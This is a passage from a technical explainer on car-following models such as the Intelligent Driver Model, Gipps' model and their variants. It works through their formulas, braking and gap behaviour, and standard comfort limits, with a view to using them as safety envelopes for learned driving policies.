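# Car-following models as acceleration and distance limits for learned driving policies

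## What car-following models are and why they might limit a learned policy

A car-following model is a formula for the acceleration of a vehicle that drives behind another one in the same lane. Engineers and physicists have written such models since the 1950s, mostly to simulate traffic, and have since used a few of them to control real cars. The formulas are short, with about half a dozen parameters, most of which stand for something a driver would recognise, such as a preferred speed or a comfortable level of braking. Neural networks now do some of the same work, but their behaviour is much harder to predict, so one idea is to use the old formulas as a written limit on the new controllers.

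A typical car-following model calculates a car's acceleration from three quantities: its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the rate at which it is approaching that vehicle. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway, 60 m behind another car at the same speed. With the motorway settings listed in Treiber and Kesting's textbook chapter *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) gives an acceleration of 0.06 m/s², which is almost zero. If the car ahead slows to 25 m/s, the approach rate rises to 5 m/s and the model gives braking of about 2.1 m/s². If instead a third car moves into the space at 30 m/s and leaves a gap of only 20 m, the model gives braking of about 2.2 m/s². The calculation does not include road grip, brake lights or the car two places ahead.

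The table gives the basic quantities. Its last column refers to the moment when the leader has slowed to 25 m/s.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | v | Speed of the controlled vehicle, the follower | 30 m/s |
| Leader's speed | v_l | Speed of the vehicle directly ahead | 25 m/s |
| Gap | s | Bumper-to-bumper distance to the leader | 60 m |
| Approach rate | Δv | v minus v_l, positive when closing in | 5 m/s |
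| Desired speed | v0 | Speed the follower would choose on an empty road | 33.3 m/s |
| Standstill distance | s0 | Smallest gap the model aims to keep, also when stopped | 2 m |
| Time gap | T | Gap beyond s0, divided by the follower's speed | setting: 1.0 s |
| Maximum acceleration | a | Strongest acceleration from rest on an empty road | 1.0 m/s² |
| Comfortable deceleration | b | Braking the model aims for in ordinary situations | 1.5 m/s² |

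The braking limit is the hardest braking the vehicle can or is allowed to perform, and simulations often set it to 8 m/s². It differs from the comfortable deceleration b, which is a target that IDM exceeds when the situation is bad enough. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³, and passengers feel it as a jolt. In the literature, "headway" can mean either a time or a distance, and the distance may or may not include the length of a car.

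### Three families of traffic models

Gipps (1981), in *A Behavioural Car-Following Model for Computer Simulation*, wanted to predict how changes to a road network would affect traffic flow. Most models of the time tied a driver's acceleration to the difference in speed from the car ahead, through constants that matched no identifiable trait of the driver or vehicle. Gipps instead started from limits, namely the strongest acceleration and braking each driver is willing to use. The driver picks a "safe speed", from which a safe stop is still possible if the vehicle ahead stops suddenly, and then goes as fast as the safe speed, the desired speed and the engine allow. In a trial simulation of three lanes of a divided highway, the model reproduced the horseshoe-shaped relation between speed and flow observed on real roads. Wilson (2001), in *An analysis of Gipps's car-following model of highway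 traffic*, reports that the UK's Transport Research Laboratory uses the model in its highway simulator, SISTM. Of the three families, this one is closest in form to a written limit because it sets several upper bounds on speed and applies the lowest.

A group of Japanese physicists around Masako Bando introduced the optimal velocity model (OVM) in 1995. *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay*, by Bando, Hasebe and colleagues, describes a driver who has one best speed for each distance to the car ahead, and who accelerates or brakes in proportion to the difference between that speed and the actual one. The group was interested in how congestion forms. On a simulated circular road, an even flow of cars becomes unstable once the density passes a critical value, and it breaks up into dense clusters that travel against the direction of driving. The driver in this model does not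 use the approach rate, so in the motorway example, the follower 60 m behind would receive the same command whether the leader was doing 30 m/s or 25 m/s.

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced IDM in 2000 in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. They wanted to reproduce jams on German freeways, and drew on a sample of about 100 traffic breakdowns. They gave the simulation only the flows and speeds that detectors had measured at the two ends of a stretch of road, up to 13 km long, and varied a single parameter, the time gap. Between those ends, the simulation produced the kinds of jam seen on the real road. They argued that OVM avoids crashes only with unrealistically quick responses, because it neglects speed differences, and that Gipps' model produces no traffic instabilities unless random fluctuations are added. IDM has since become the standard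 choice. In *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) counted 3,458 citations of IDM, more than for any other classic car-following model.

The second of those complaints matters to anyone who wants to use the formula in a controller, where the capacity to produce stop-and-go waves is a defect. A traffic model is supposed to produce these waves because real traffic has them, and Treiber and Kesting list the capacity for such instabilities among the properties any car-following model should have.

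Moving IDM from simulation to real cars was nevertheless a short step. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and slows down automatically behind slower traffic, already measures the gap and the approach rate, so it has everything IDM needs. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, found one serious obstacle, which is that IDM brakes too hard at a cut-in, when another vehicle moves into the lane directly ahead and the gap suddenly shrinks. In their simulation, a car cuts in 10 m ahead while both cars drive at 80 km/h. IDM brakes at up to 8 m/s², the most the simulation allows, even though the cars are not getting any closer. Their variant also considers what would happen if the leader kept its current acceleration, and it brakes at no more than 2 m/s² in the same situation. This variant, with further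 confidential extensions, went into test cars.

IDM did less well in later trials. Milanés and Shladover (2014), in *Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data*, ran it on production Infiniti cars with a time gap T of 1.1 s. The ride was mostly smooth, but the car responded to its leader later than the factory ACC did, and the distance varied between 38 and 53 m, so a driver would hardly have felt that the car was following. Much of this comes from the formula rather than the car. Near its desired speed, IDM settles at a larger gap than T prescribes. With this trial's settings, the equilibrium gap at the top speed of 29.5 m/s is about 52 m.

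### Why a learned policy needs a limit from outside

A learned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that learns from data or by trial and error which action to take for each observation. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, the designer writes a reward that scores each moment of driving, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the total score is high. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues for this method because vehicles can learn effective control without a human supplying the rules. In the driving task in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), the learned agent drives the third car in a line whose first car replays recorded speed profiles. The agent outputs one number, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and is rewarded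 for following smoothly and damping stop-and-go waves.

Learned driving policies have been tested on real roads. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes a November 2022 experiment in which Jang and colleagues put learned controllers on 100 vehicles on the I-24 freeway in Nashville to smooth the traffic around them.

It is hard to know what a trained network will do, because it has no equivalent of IDM's comfortable deceleration, a single number that an engineer can look up and change. The hardest braking the network will ever command depends on all its weights and on every observation it may meet, so gentle braking in a million test situations does not guarantee gentle braking in the next one. Rewarding smoothness during training helps, but it only discourages jerky driving on average. Researchers therefore tend to measure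 smoothness from a policy's observed behavior. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021), for instance, takes the share of time steps at which a policy switches its action and averages it over 20 evaluation runs, some of them in a highway simulator. This average describes those 20 runs but does not limit how the policy behaves in others.

Some in the industry share this worry. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that a network which turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands risks "black box failures", because it is hard to understand how it reaches a decision. Waymo's robotaxis have a separate validation layer that checks each trajectory the learned driver proposes against physical constraints and traffic law. Not everyone agrees that this is necessary. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to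 self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that pursue the more unified design, and points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has the longest record. Waymo's validation layer is itself based on AI, so it is only partly an example of a written limit, and Waymo's post gives no formula for the constraints.

A written limit here assigns a range of permitted accelerations to every combination of speed, gap and approach rate. The envelope is the set of states and accelerations that the limit permits. An engineer can read the envelope, argue about it and compute its edge without knowing anything about the network that operates inside it. But the engineer cannot use the output of an unmodified car-following model as the edge. In the example, IDM brakes at 2.1 m/s², as a cautious driver would. If the leader holds its 25 m/s, steady braking at 0.2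 m/s² is enough to avoid contact, so a rule of "brake at least as hard as IDM" would overrule many policies that were in no danger of a collision.

### Four uses of the same formula

A claim that a learned driving system "uses IDM" can mean four different things, and they differ greatly in what they promise.

A car-following model can control the car directly, without learning, as it does in the ACC test cars. Anything proved about the model then holds on the road to the extent that the sensors and brakes behave as the proof assumes.

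A car-following model can be a training target. Zhou and colleagues cite Hart and colleagues (2024), who built a reward from IDM's desired time gap, desired speed, and maximum and comfortable accelerations. The policy learns to drive in that style, but nothing enforces the style after training, and the policy may behave very differently in situations that were rare in training. Zhou and colleagues raise a related concern about hybrids of IDM and machine learning in general, which risk losing physical consistency because part of the system remains a black box.

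A car-following model constrains a policy most strongly when it serves as a run-time limit. A safety filter checks the network's actions before the vehicle carries them out and changes an action only when it would leave the safety envelope. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a component of roughly this kind, a safety check with a short time horizon, to a learned highway agent. In simulation, the check also sped up learning because the agent had to restart less often. Whether a car-following formula should define the check is a separate decision. Cao and colleagues (2022), in another study that the IDM review covers, use IDM more loosely, as a minimum standard of performance. The vehicle adopts the learned policy only where it does better than IDM would. This protects against a policy that is worse than the formula by the chosen measure, but it doesn't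 limit any single acceleration.

Finally, the model can control the other cars in a simulation. Many studies of automated driving place a new controller in simulated traffic made up of IDM vehicles. In this role, the formula does not limit the policy. IDM vehicles do not hit the car ahead as long as they can brake hard enough, so a policy may avoid crashes among them partly because of how they drive. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the IDM, like any collision-free model, is unsuitable for evaluating driving safety.

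### Three properties one might hope to import

A car-following model can be used as a limit in the hope that the learned policy will inherit three properties. Bounded acceleration means that the vehicle never brakes or speeds up harder than a stated value. A safe gap means that it keeps far enough back to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. String stability means that a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from vehicle to vehicle along a line. A proof of one property is no evidence for the others, and improving one can weaken another.

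Car-following systems are often safe without being string-stable. Treiber and Kesting describe IDM as accident-free except with very unrealistic parameters, but it can amplify or damp stop-and-go waves depending on its parameters and the traffic density. Commercial systems can also be unstable on real roads. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) reports road tests of seven car models from two makes, all on sale in 2018, and all seven were string-unstable. Milanés and Shladover had earlier observed that a line of four cars using factory ACC amplified the first car's speed changes.

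Gentle acceleration can also reduce string stability. According to Zhou and colleagues, the maximum acceleration a affects stability most, and IDM is stable with nearly all other plausible settings when a is above 1.5 m/s². The textbook's typical motorway value is 1.0 m/s². Kesting and colleagues observe that softer braking generally reduces string stability too, although in their simulations the softer-braking car also passed on a smaller disturbance, which made up for the loss.

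The conflict between gentle braking and a safe gap is the clearest, as a second cut-in from the same study shows. The follower is travelling at 110 km/h when a car at 80 km/h moves in 10 m ahead. Even if the other car holds its speed, the follower must brake at about 3.5 m/s² to avoid a collision. A filter that capped braking at a comfortable 2 m/s² would need a 17 m gap to slow the follower to 80 km/h in time, so it would make a collision unavoidable. Anyone who combines both limits in one envelope has to decide beforehand which takes priority.

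## Choosing the acceleration law: what each model bounds and what it leaves unbounded

A designer has to know which accelerations a car-following formula can produce before using it as a limit. IDM and Gipps' model never exceed a stated maximum acceleration, but at motorway speed OVM can produce more acceleration than an ordinary engine can deliver. At that speed, all three models can also produce harder braking than tyres can deliver.

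IDM computes the follower's acceleration, dv/dt, as

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v0)^δ − (s∗/s)²]

with s∗ = s0 + max(0, v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b)))

Here s∗ is the desired gap, and the exponent δ, usually 4, determines how late the acceleration fades as the car nears its desired speed v0. The earlier table defines the other symbols. The bracket subtracts a speed term and a gap term from 1. Neither term can be negative, so the acceleration never exceeds a. The formula sets no upper limit on either term, so it doesn't limit braking. Halving the gap quadruples the gap term, which grows without bound as the gap approaches zero. The speed term can also cause hard braking on an empty road. With a = 1 m/s², a car that enters an 80 km/h zone at 120 km/h brakes at 4.1 m/s².

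Gipps' model computes the speed for the next time step. In the simplified version in *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, the rule is

v(t + Δt) = min[v + a·Δt, v0, v_safe]

with v_safe = −b·Δt + √(b²·Δt² + v_l² + 2b·(s − s0))

The step Δt, typically 1.1 s, is also the driver's reaction time, and v_safe is Gipps' safe speed, which assumes that both cars brake at b. The speed rises by at most a·Δt per step, so a again limits acceleration, but b does not limit braking. If v_safe suddenly drops, the car slows to it in one step, and the only limit is that its speed cannot fall below zero. A car travelling at 120 km/h can therefore brake at up to 30 m/s². Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, adds that when the gap is smaller than s0 and the leader is slow, the expression under the square root can be negative, in which case the model returns no speed.

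OVM is the shortest of the three:

dv/dt = (V(s) − v) / τ

In OVM, V(s) is the driver's best speed for the gap, which rises from zero to v0, and τ is the time over which the driver adjusts. Because V(s) cannot fall below zero, braking cannot exceed v/τ, but this limit is of little use. With τ = 1 s and v0 = 120 km/h, the model can brake at 33 m/s² and accelerate from rest at the same rate. Keeping the acceleration below 3 m/s² would take a τ of 11 s, which is far too slow for following another car. *Effect of adaptive cruise control systems on mixed traffic flow* therefore adds separate limits to a law of this kind, 3 m/s² for acceleration and 10 m/s² for braking, and a Gipps-style rule for cases where the equation gives too little braking.

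| Model | Maximum acceleration | Maximum braking | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | a | None | Finite while the gap and speeds change smoothly, but without a ceiling; unbounded at a cut-in |
| Simplified Gipps | a | v/Δt while the gap is at least s0 (30 m/s² at 120 km/h) | No limit, because acceleration changes in steps |
| OVM | (v0 − v)/τ (33 m/s² from rest with τ = 1 s) | v/τ (33 m/s² at 120 km/h with τ = 1 s) | As for IDM |

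### IDM's braking strategy

The missing floor in IDM is partly deliberate. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle. The steady braking that would bring it to rest exactly at the obstacle is b_kin = v²/(2s), the kinematic deceleration. The approach rate equals the car's own speed here, so the last part of s∗ becomes v²/(2√(a·b)). Leaving out the other terms for the moment reduces IDM to

dv/dt = −a · [v² / (2√(a·b)·s)]² = −b_kin² / b

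The maximum acceleration a cancels out. If the situation requires a deceleration of exactly b, the car brakes at b. If it requires 2b, the car brakes at 4b, twice as hard as necessary. If it requires b/2, the car brakes at only b/4 and has to brake harder later.

This overreaction corrects itself. While the car brakes, the gap shrinks at the rate v and the speed falls at the rate b_kin²/b. Putting both into the time derivative of v²/(2s) gives

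db_kin/dt = (v·b_kin / (s·b)) · (b − b_kin)

The factor in front is positive, so b_kin falls when it is above b and rises when it is below. An emergency therefore turns into an ordinary stop, provided the brakes can deliver the commanded deceleration.

For example, if a car travelling at 54 km/h is 60 m from the stop line when the light turns red, b_kin is 1.9 m/s². The short formula gives braking of 3.5 m/s² with b = 1 m/s², but only 0.9 m/s² with b = 4 m/s². With the textbook's city settings, the full equation gives 4.7 and 1.5 m/s², because it includes the terms left out above, which make the car more cautious.

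A low b makes a car brake early and hard, although the name "comfortable deceleration" suggests the opposite to someone setting a limit. With b = 1.5 m/s², the short formula reaches the usual braking limit of 8 m/s² when b_kin is only 3.5 m/s². As long as b_kin stays below 8 m/s², a car braking at its limit is braking harder than it needs to and can recover.

### A cut-in at 120 km/h

The reserve can make the model brake too hard even when the gap is not closing. Suppose a car is travelling at its desired speed of 120 km/h, with T = 1 s, s0 = 2 m and a = 1 m/s², and another car moves in 10 m ahead at the same speed. The desired gap s∗ is 2 + 33.3 = 35.3 m, and the speed term cancels the 1 in the bracket, leaving −(35.3/10)², or about 12.5 m/s² of braking. *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* puts emergency braking on a dry road at up to 10 m/s², so the car cannot carry out the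 command. If both drivers held their speed, the car would not need to brake at all to avoid contact.

Gipps' model, with its own motorway settings, brakes at only 0.8 m/s² in the same situation, because its safe speed accounts for the long distance the leader would also need to stop. OVM does worst, braking at 25 m/s² if τ is 1 s and V(s) is the speed at which 10 m would be the proper gap, (s − s0)/T = 8 m/s.

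IDM's braking becomes absurdly hard if the other car is also slower. With that car at 90 km/h, s∗ rises to 149 m and the formula returns a deceleration of 221 m/s², more than twenty times the acceleration of gravity. Steady braking at 3.5 m/s² would be enough to avoid contact. Such values are easy to miss because simulations cap deceleration and a real car's brakes limit it.

### Where the equation breaks down

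Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* that the IDM equation has no sensible solution from some physically possible starting points. Their simplest example is a stationary car whose gap is smaller than s0. Whatever the leader is doing, IDM gives the car an acceleration of a·[1 − (s0/s)²], which is negative, so the car reverses. With a = 1 m/s², s0 = 2 m and a gap of 1.5 m, it accelerates backwards at about 0.8 m/s². The "max" in the definition of s∗ does not prevent this, because s0 is outside it. Such starting points can arise in simulations whenever cars change lanes or join from a ramp.

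In a more extreme example, the follower starts at rest with a gap of 1 m and a desired speed of 1 m/s. Its speed goes to minus infinity in about a second, and the equation has no solution after that. The speed term should restrain the follower, but once it is reversing faster than 1 m/s, the term accelerates it further backwards, because an even power such as v⁴ is positive for negative speeds too. Albeaik and colleagues prove that this can happen for a range of settings, but their proof requires the desired speed to be below roughly s0/T. With motorway values of s0 and T, that limit is about 2 m/s, so the proof does not cover ordinary motorway driving, although the follower can still reverse with ordinary settings.

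They then compare several repairs. One replaces negative speeds with zero when updating the car's position. The car stands still, but the model's internal speed variable keeps falling and must climb back to zero before the car can start. The car therefore starts too late, and the delay is longer when the initial gap is smaller. Another repair fades out the gap term at very low speeds, below 0.1 m/s in their simulations. This keeps speed non-negative and lets the car start promptly, but the guarantee of a minimum gap assumes that the leader never drops below some positive speed, which excludes a queue at a red light.

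The repair with the fewest drawbacks sets the car's acceleration to zero when the car is stationary and the gap is less than s0, and otherwise applies IDM unchanged. This makes the acceleration discontinuous, but Albeaik and colleagues prove that a unique solution still exists as long as the leader stops only finitely often, and that the original model's lower bound on the gap still holds. The repair adds no parameters. It seems the obvious version to start from when using IDM in a written limit.

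Another of their variants also caps braking, as most programmers do first. This guarantees that a solution exists, but the follower can drive through the leader. In their example, the follower starts at 5 m/s, 1.5 m behind a car starting from rest, and can brake at no more than 1 m/s², so it needs 12.5 m to stop. The simulated follower brakes throughout but still passes through the leader and comes out in front, and the equations contain no check for collisions.

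Clipping the output in code therefore amounts to using a different model. Simulators such as SUMO and Aimsun clip unbounded quantities, and Albeaik and colleagues warn that the results may then correspond to no version of the original equations. The proof of IDM's minimum gap depends on braking that grows without limit as the gap closes, so it doesn't cover a clipped program, even one that behaves identically in nearly every run. Jin shows that limiting the braking can also cause a collision. Newell's model, a simpler rule, never collides but may brake at 18.75 m/s². If braking is capped at a comfortable level, a car approaching a stationary leader at 30 m/s runs into it.

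Smoothing the acceleration cap does not necessarily help. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) notes that hard bounds can make a model unstable or cause collisions, but that softening them with a filter adds inertia, which can also destabilise the traffic. Real brakes limit every command anyway, so a designer cannot avoid the capped model and has to base the safety argument on it from the start.

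### Reversing at the stop line and braking a kilometre early

IDM also has milder faults that appear from ordinary starting points. Jin found that a car approaching a stationary leader reverses slightly at the end. Near the final stop, the equation behaves like a damped spring. With the parameters of the original IDM paper (a = 0.73 m/s², T = 1.6 s, s0 = 2 m), the damping is too weak to prevent an overshoot, so the car stops a little inside s0 and then backs out. By Jin's formula, this effect should disappear when T is at least √(2·s0/a). That threshold is 2.3 s with these values and 2 s with the textbook's motorway settings, both longer than the time gap in use. The repair that holds a stopped car still when it is inside s0 removes the reversing but not the slight overshoot.

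In the same simulation, the car travels at 120 km/h and begins to brake more than 1,000 m from the stationary leader, although a driver with a reaction time of 1 s who brakes at 1.67 m/s² needs only about 366 m to stop. Jin considers this early braking a safety matter too, because engineers time traffic signals for human braking distances. But at 1,000 m, IDM brakes at only about 0.2 m/s², so following drivers would hardly notice it at first. Early braking is a bigger problem in a limit than in a controller, because a rule that forbids accelerations above IDM's would not let a learned policy hold 120 km/h with a stationary car a kilometre away.

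### The Improved IDM

The Improved IDM (IIDM), from Treiber and Kesting's textbook chapter, fixes several of these faults by changing the formula in two places, without adding a parameter.

The first change is to the acceleration on an empty road, a_free. Up to the desired speed it stays as it was, a·[1 − (v/v0)^δ]. Above the desired speed it becomes

a_free = −b · [1 − (v0/v)^(a·δ/b)]

The bracketed term lies between 0 and 1, so a car that is merely too fast never brakes harder than b. At the start of the 80 km/h zone, braking falls from 4.1 to 1.0 m/s².

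The other change concerns the gap. Let z = s∗/s, so that z is above 1 when the car is closer than it should be. For speeds up to v0, the new rule is

dv/dt = a·(1 − z²) if z ≥ 1

dv/dt = a_free · (1 − z^(2a/a_free)) if z < 1

Both lines give zero at z = 1, so the car settles at a gap of exactly s0 + v·T. The original IDM settles at a larger gap because its speed term reduces the available acceleration. At 108 km/h with the motorway settings, the equilibrium gap is 32 m, compared with 55 m in the original IDM. Above the desired speed, the acceleration is a_free plus a·(1 − z²) when the car is too close, and a_free alone otherwise.

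The Improved IDM also brakes less early. A car at its desired speed now keeps that speed until the gap falls below s∗, so with Jin's settings it starts braking at about 560 m instead of more than 1,000 m. Braking after a cut-in hardly improves, falling from 12.5 to 11.5 m/s² in the 120 km/h example.

### The cruise-control model

IDM and the Improved IDM overreact to cut-ins because they allow for the worst case, in which the leader suddenly brakes to a standstill. Human drivers in dense traffic mostly assume this won't happen. *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* turns that assumption into a second formula, the constant-acceleration heuristic (CAH). The heuristic assumes that both cars keep their accelerations constant over the next few seconds, that the follower reacts without delay, and that any gap above zero is acceptable. It also underlies the gentler variant that Kesting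 and colleagues put into test cars. The chapter combines the heuristic with the Improved IDM in a model for adaptive cruise control.

The first step is to calculate the highest acceleration that avoids a collision under these assumptions. If the follower is faster and both cars are still moving when they come closest, it is

a_CAH = a_l − Δv² / (2s)

where a_l is the leader's acceleration, counted as at most a. If the follower is not faster, the second term drops out. If the leader is braking so hard that both cars will have stopped by then, the formula instead compares stopping distances:

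a_CAH = v²·a_l / (v_l² − 2s·a_l)

Next, the model compares a_CAH with the acceleration from the Improved IDM, a_IIDM. If a_IIDM is the higher of the two, there is no overreaction to correct and the car uses a_IIDM. Otherwise it uses a mixture:

a_ACC = (1 − c)·a_IIDM + c·[a_CAH + b·tanh((a_IIDM − a_CAH)/b)]

Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the square bracket can fall below a_CAH by at most b. The new parameter c is the "coolness factor". At c = 0 the car follows the Improved IDM. At c = 1 it would be reckless at very small gaps, so the chapter recommends 0.99, which keeps one per cent of the Improved IDM's response.

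In the 120 km/h cut-in, neither car is accelerating and the gap is not closing, so a_CAH is zero and the follower brakes at 1.6 m/s². The table compares the models in this case and two others, all using the motorway settings. Its minimum is the smallest constant deceleration that avoids contact if the leader holds its speed.

| Situation | Minimum | IDM | Improved IDM | Cruise-control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
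| 108 km/h, leader at 90 km/h, gap 60 m | 0.2 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |
| 120 km/h, cut-in at 120 km/h, gap 10 m | 0 m/s² | 12.5 m/s² | 11.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| 120 km/h, cut-in at 90 km/h, gap 10 m | 3.5 m/s² | 221 m/s² | 220 m/s² | 7.1 m/s² |

Of the three models, only the cruise-control model gives commands that a car could carry out in every row. It still has no limit on how hard it can brake, because one per cent of an unbounded quantity is unbounded. It would also need changes before it could serve as the edge of an envelope, because in the first row it brakes six times as hard as necessary.

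The model gives up protection against a leader that brakes without warning while the gap is still short. After the cut-in, full braking at 8 m/s² would widen the gap by 4 m within one second, whereas braking at 1.6 m/s² takes more than two. Suppose the leader makes an emergency stop just after moving in, and both cars can brake at 8 m/s². At 120 km/h the follower covers the 10 m gap in 0.3 s, so it hits the leader if it starts braking any later than that. The heuristic assumes no delay. It also needs the leader's acceleration, which the car has to estimate from noisy measurements.

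### SEIDM, a variant for denser traffic

*SEIDM* (Yao and Luo, 2026), a more recent variant, also addresses IDM's large gaps. It multiplies IDM's gap term by a risk factor raised to a power r. The larger of two ratios sets this factor, with a smooth transition where they are close. The first ratio is a threshold of 2.7 s divided by the time to collision, which is the time until the cars would touch at their current speeds. The second is the desired time gap T divided by the actual one. A factor above 1 makes the car brake harder than under IDM, and a factor below 1 lets it follow more closely. With r = 0 the model is plain IDM.

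Yao and Luo tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 40 cars per lane, a desired speed of 100 km/h and a speed limit of 95 km/h. With r = 0.6, the average spacing fell from 102.67 to 83.64 m and throughput rose from 925 to 1,136 vehicles per hour. The traffic settled in about 1,480 s instead of 2,472 s. In the emergency-braking test, peak braking increased from 4.05 to 4.79 m/s², and at r = 1 it reached 5.32 m/s². They acknowledge that the gain in efficiency comes with harsher braking.

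The comparison leaves out the Improved IDM, which would probably have done better on spacing. IDM's 102.67 m is the equilibrium gap its equation predicts at 95 km/h. The intended gap, s0 + v·T, is 44 m, and the Improved IDM is built to settle there without an extra parameter. The evidence for SEIDM's safety also comes from simulation. The paper's stability analysis shows that speeds stay bounded but does not establish a minimum gap, and the modified braking term is still unbounded.

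### Choosing numbers for a, b and jerk

The natural reference for these numbers is ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control. The current text is the third edition, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), which absorbed ISO 22179, an older standard for systems that work down to standstill, "with minor changes". A draft revision is dated May 2026, and its public comment period ends on 4 August 2026, according to the German standards body's entry for the draft, DIN's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026). Anyone who copies limits from the 2018 edition should therefore check them against its successor.

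The standard's limits vary with speed. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) reports that, above 20 m/s, ISO 22179 limits average braking over two seconds to 3.5 m/s² and the rate at which braking builds up to 2.5 m/s³. Below 5 m/s, the limits are 5 m/s² and 5 m/s³. For ISO 15622 itself, *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* gives the same range for braking and an acceleration limit that falls from 4 to 2 m/s² as speed increases. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) cites the 2018 edition for limits of 2 m/s² on acceleration, averaged over one second, and 3.5 m/s² on braking.

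Setting *a* between 1.5 and 2 m/s² fits these limits and ordinary driving. Jin points to recent trajectory data in which passenger cars typically accelerate at 1.2 to 2.0 m/s², well above the 0.73 m/s² of the original IDM paper. Zhou and colleagues found that a higher *a* also helps string stability. In plain IDM, however, *a* also multiplies the gap term, so raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s² increases the braking in the 120 km/h cut-in from 12.5 to 18.7 m/s², while the cruise-control model's braking barely changes. Any single value is also a simplification; *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) reports that Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, uses acceleration limits that change with speed.

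A value of 1.5 to 2 m/s² is reasonable for b, because *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* places comfortable braking below 2 m/s² and treats values under about 1 m/s² as meaningless in IDM. The braking limit has to be a separate number, and the standard's 3.5 m/s² is probably too low for a policy that drives alone. ISO describes cruise control as partial automation that supports a driver. It does not require the system to respond to stationary objects and expects it to stop behind another vehicle only "within its limited deceleration capabilities", which leaves the rest to the driver. Without a driver, the limit has to be closer to what the road allows, which the textbook chapter gives as up to 10 m/s² when dry, about 6 m/s² when wet and less than 2 m/s² on ice.

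Jerk limits are the least settled. The textbook chapter calls jerk up to 1.5 m/s³ comfortable. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) calls up to 1 m/s³ comfortable and up to 2 m/s³ acceptable, and labels anything higher "unsafe", although the cruise-control standard permits more. It also matters which acceleration is measured. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, 2026), which builds comfort limits into a learned policy's choice of actions, judges comfort by the acceleration the car achieves rather than the one the policy commands. Its driver profiles allow harder braking than acceleration but use the same jerk limit in both directions.

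A jerk limit for ordinary driving cannot also apply in an emergency. In the cut-in at 90 km/h, steady braking at 3.5 m/s² would just avoid contact, but only if it began at full strength. With a jerk limit of 2.5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 s to reach that level, and the follower would hit the other car first because it would need 10.5 m and the gap is only 10 m. With a jerk limit of 10 m/s³ and braking of up to 8 m/s², the follower would match the other car's speed with about 2.5 m of the gap left.

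## Setting the following distance: what the collision-free proofs assume

A limit on acceleration prevents a collision only if the vehicle starts braking early enough, so the limit must be combined with a minimum gap. Gipps derived one from a worst case in which the leader brakes to a standstill without warning and the follower has to stop behind it. Later safety rules for automated cars use the same calculation with other assumptions about braking and reaction time. Depending on those assumptions, the required gap at motorway speed can range from about 30 m to more than 100 m.

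### From stopping distances to a safe speed

The version of Gipps' model in *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* assumes that both cars brake at the same constant deceleration b. The follower keeps its speed for a reaction time Δt before it brakes, and a gap of at least s0 must remain between the cars once both have stopped.

The leader travels v_l²/(2b) before it stops. The follower travels v·Δt during the reaction time and another v²/(2b) while braking. The gap at the start has to cover the difference between the two, plus s0:

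s ≥ s0 + v·Δt + v²/(2b) − v_l²/(2b)

If both cars have the same speed and the same b, their braking distances cancel and the follower needs a gap of only s0 + v·Δt, for any value of b. At 30 m/s with a reaction time of 1 s, that is 30 m plus s0.

To find the highest speed that a given gap allows, multiply the inequality by 2b and collect the terms in v:

v² + 2b·Δt·v ≤ v_l² + 2b·(s − s0)

The positive root of this quadratic is Gipps' safe speed, v_safe, in the form given earlier.

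In the motorway example, the leader has slowed to 25 m/s and the gap is 60 m. With Δt = 1 s, s0 = 2 m and b = 3.5 m/s², the safe speed is 28.8 m/s, so a follower travelling at 30 m/s must slow slightly. With b = 8 m/s², the safe speed is 32.2 m/s and the follower may keep its speed.

A car that starts out satisfying the inequality also never brakes harder than b, at least behind a stationary leader. Jin proves this, and that the car never reverses, for a version of the model with very short time steps. The extreme braking that Gipps' model can produce comes from outside events, such as cut-ins, that violate the inequality.

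*Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* points out a problem with using one value of b for everything. If b is the hardest braking the car can manage, the model avoids accidents but brakes at full force every time. If b is a comfortable value, the follower may hit a leader that brakes harder than b.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

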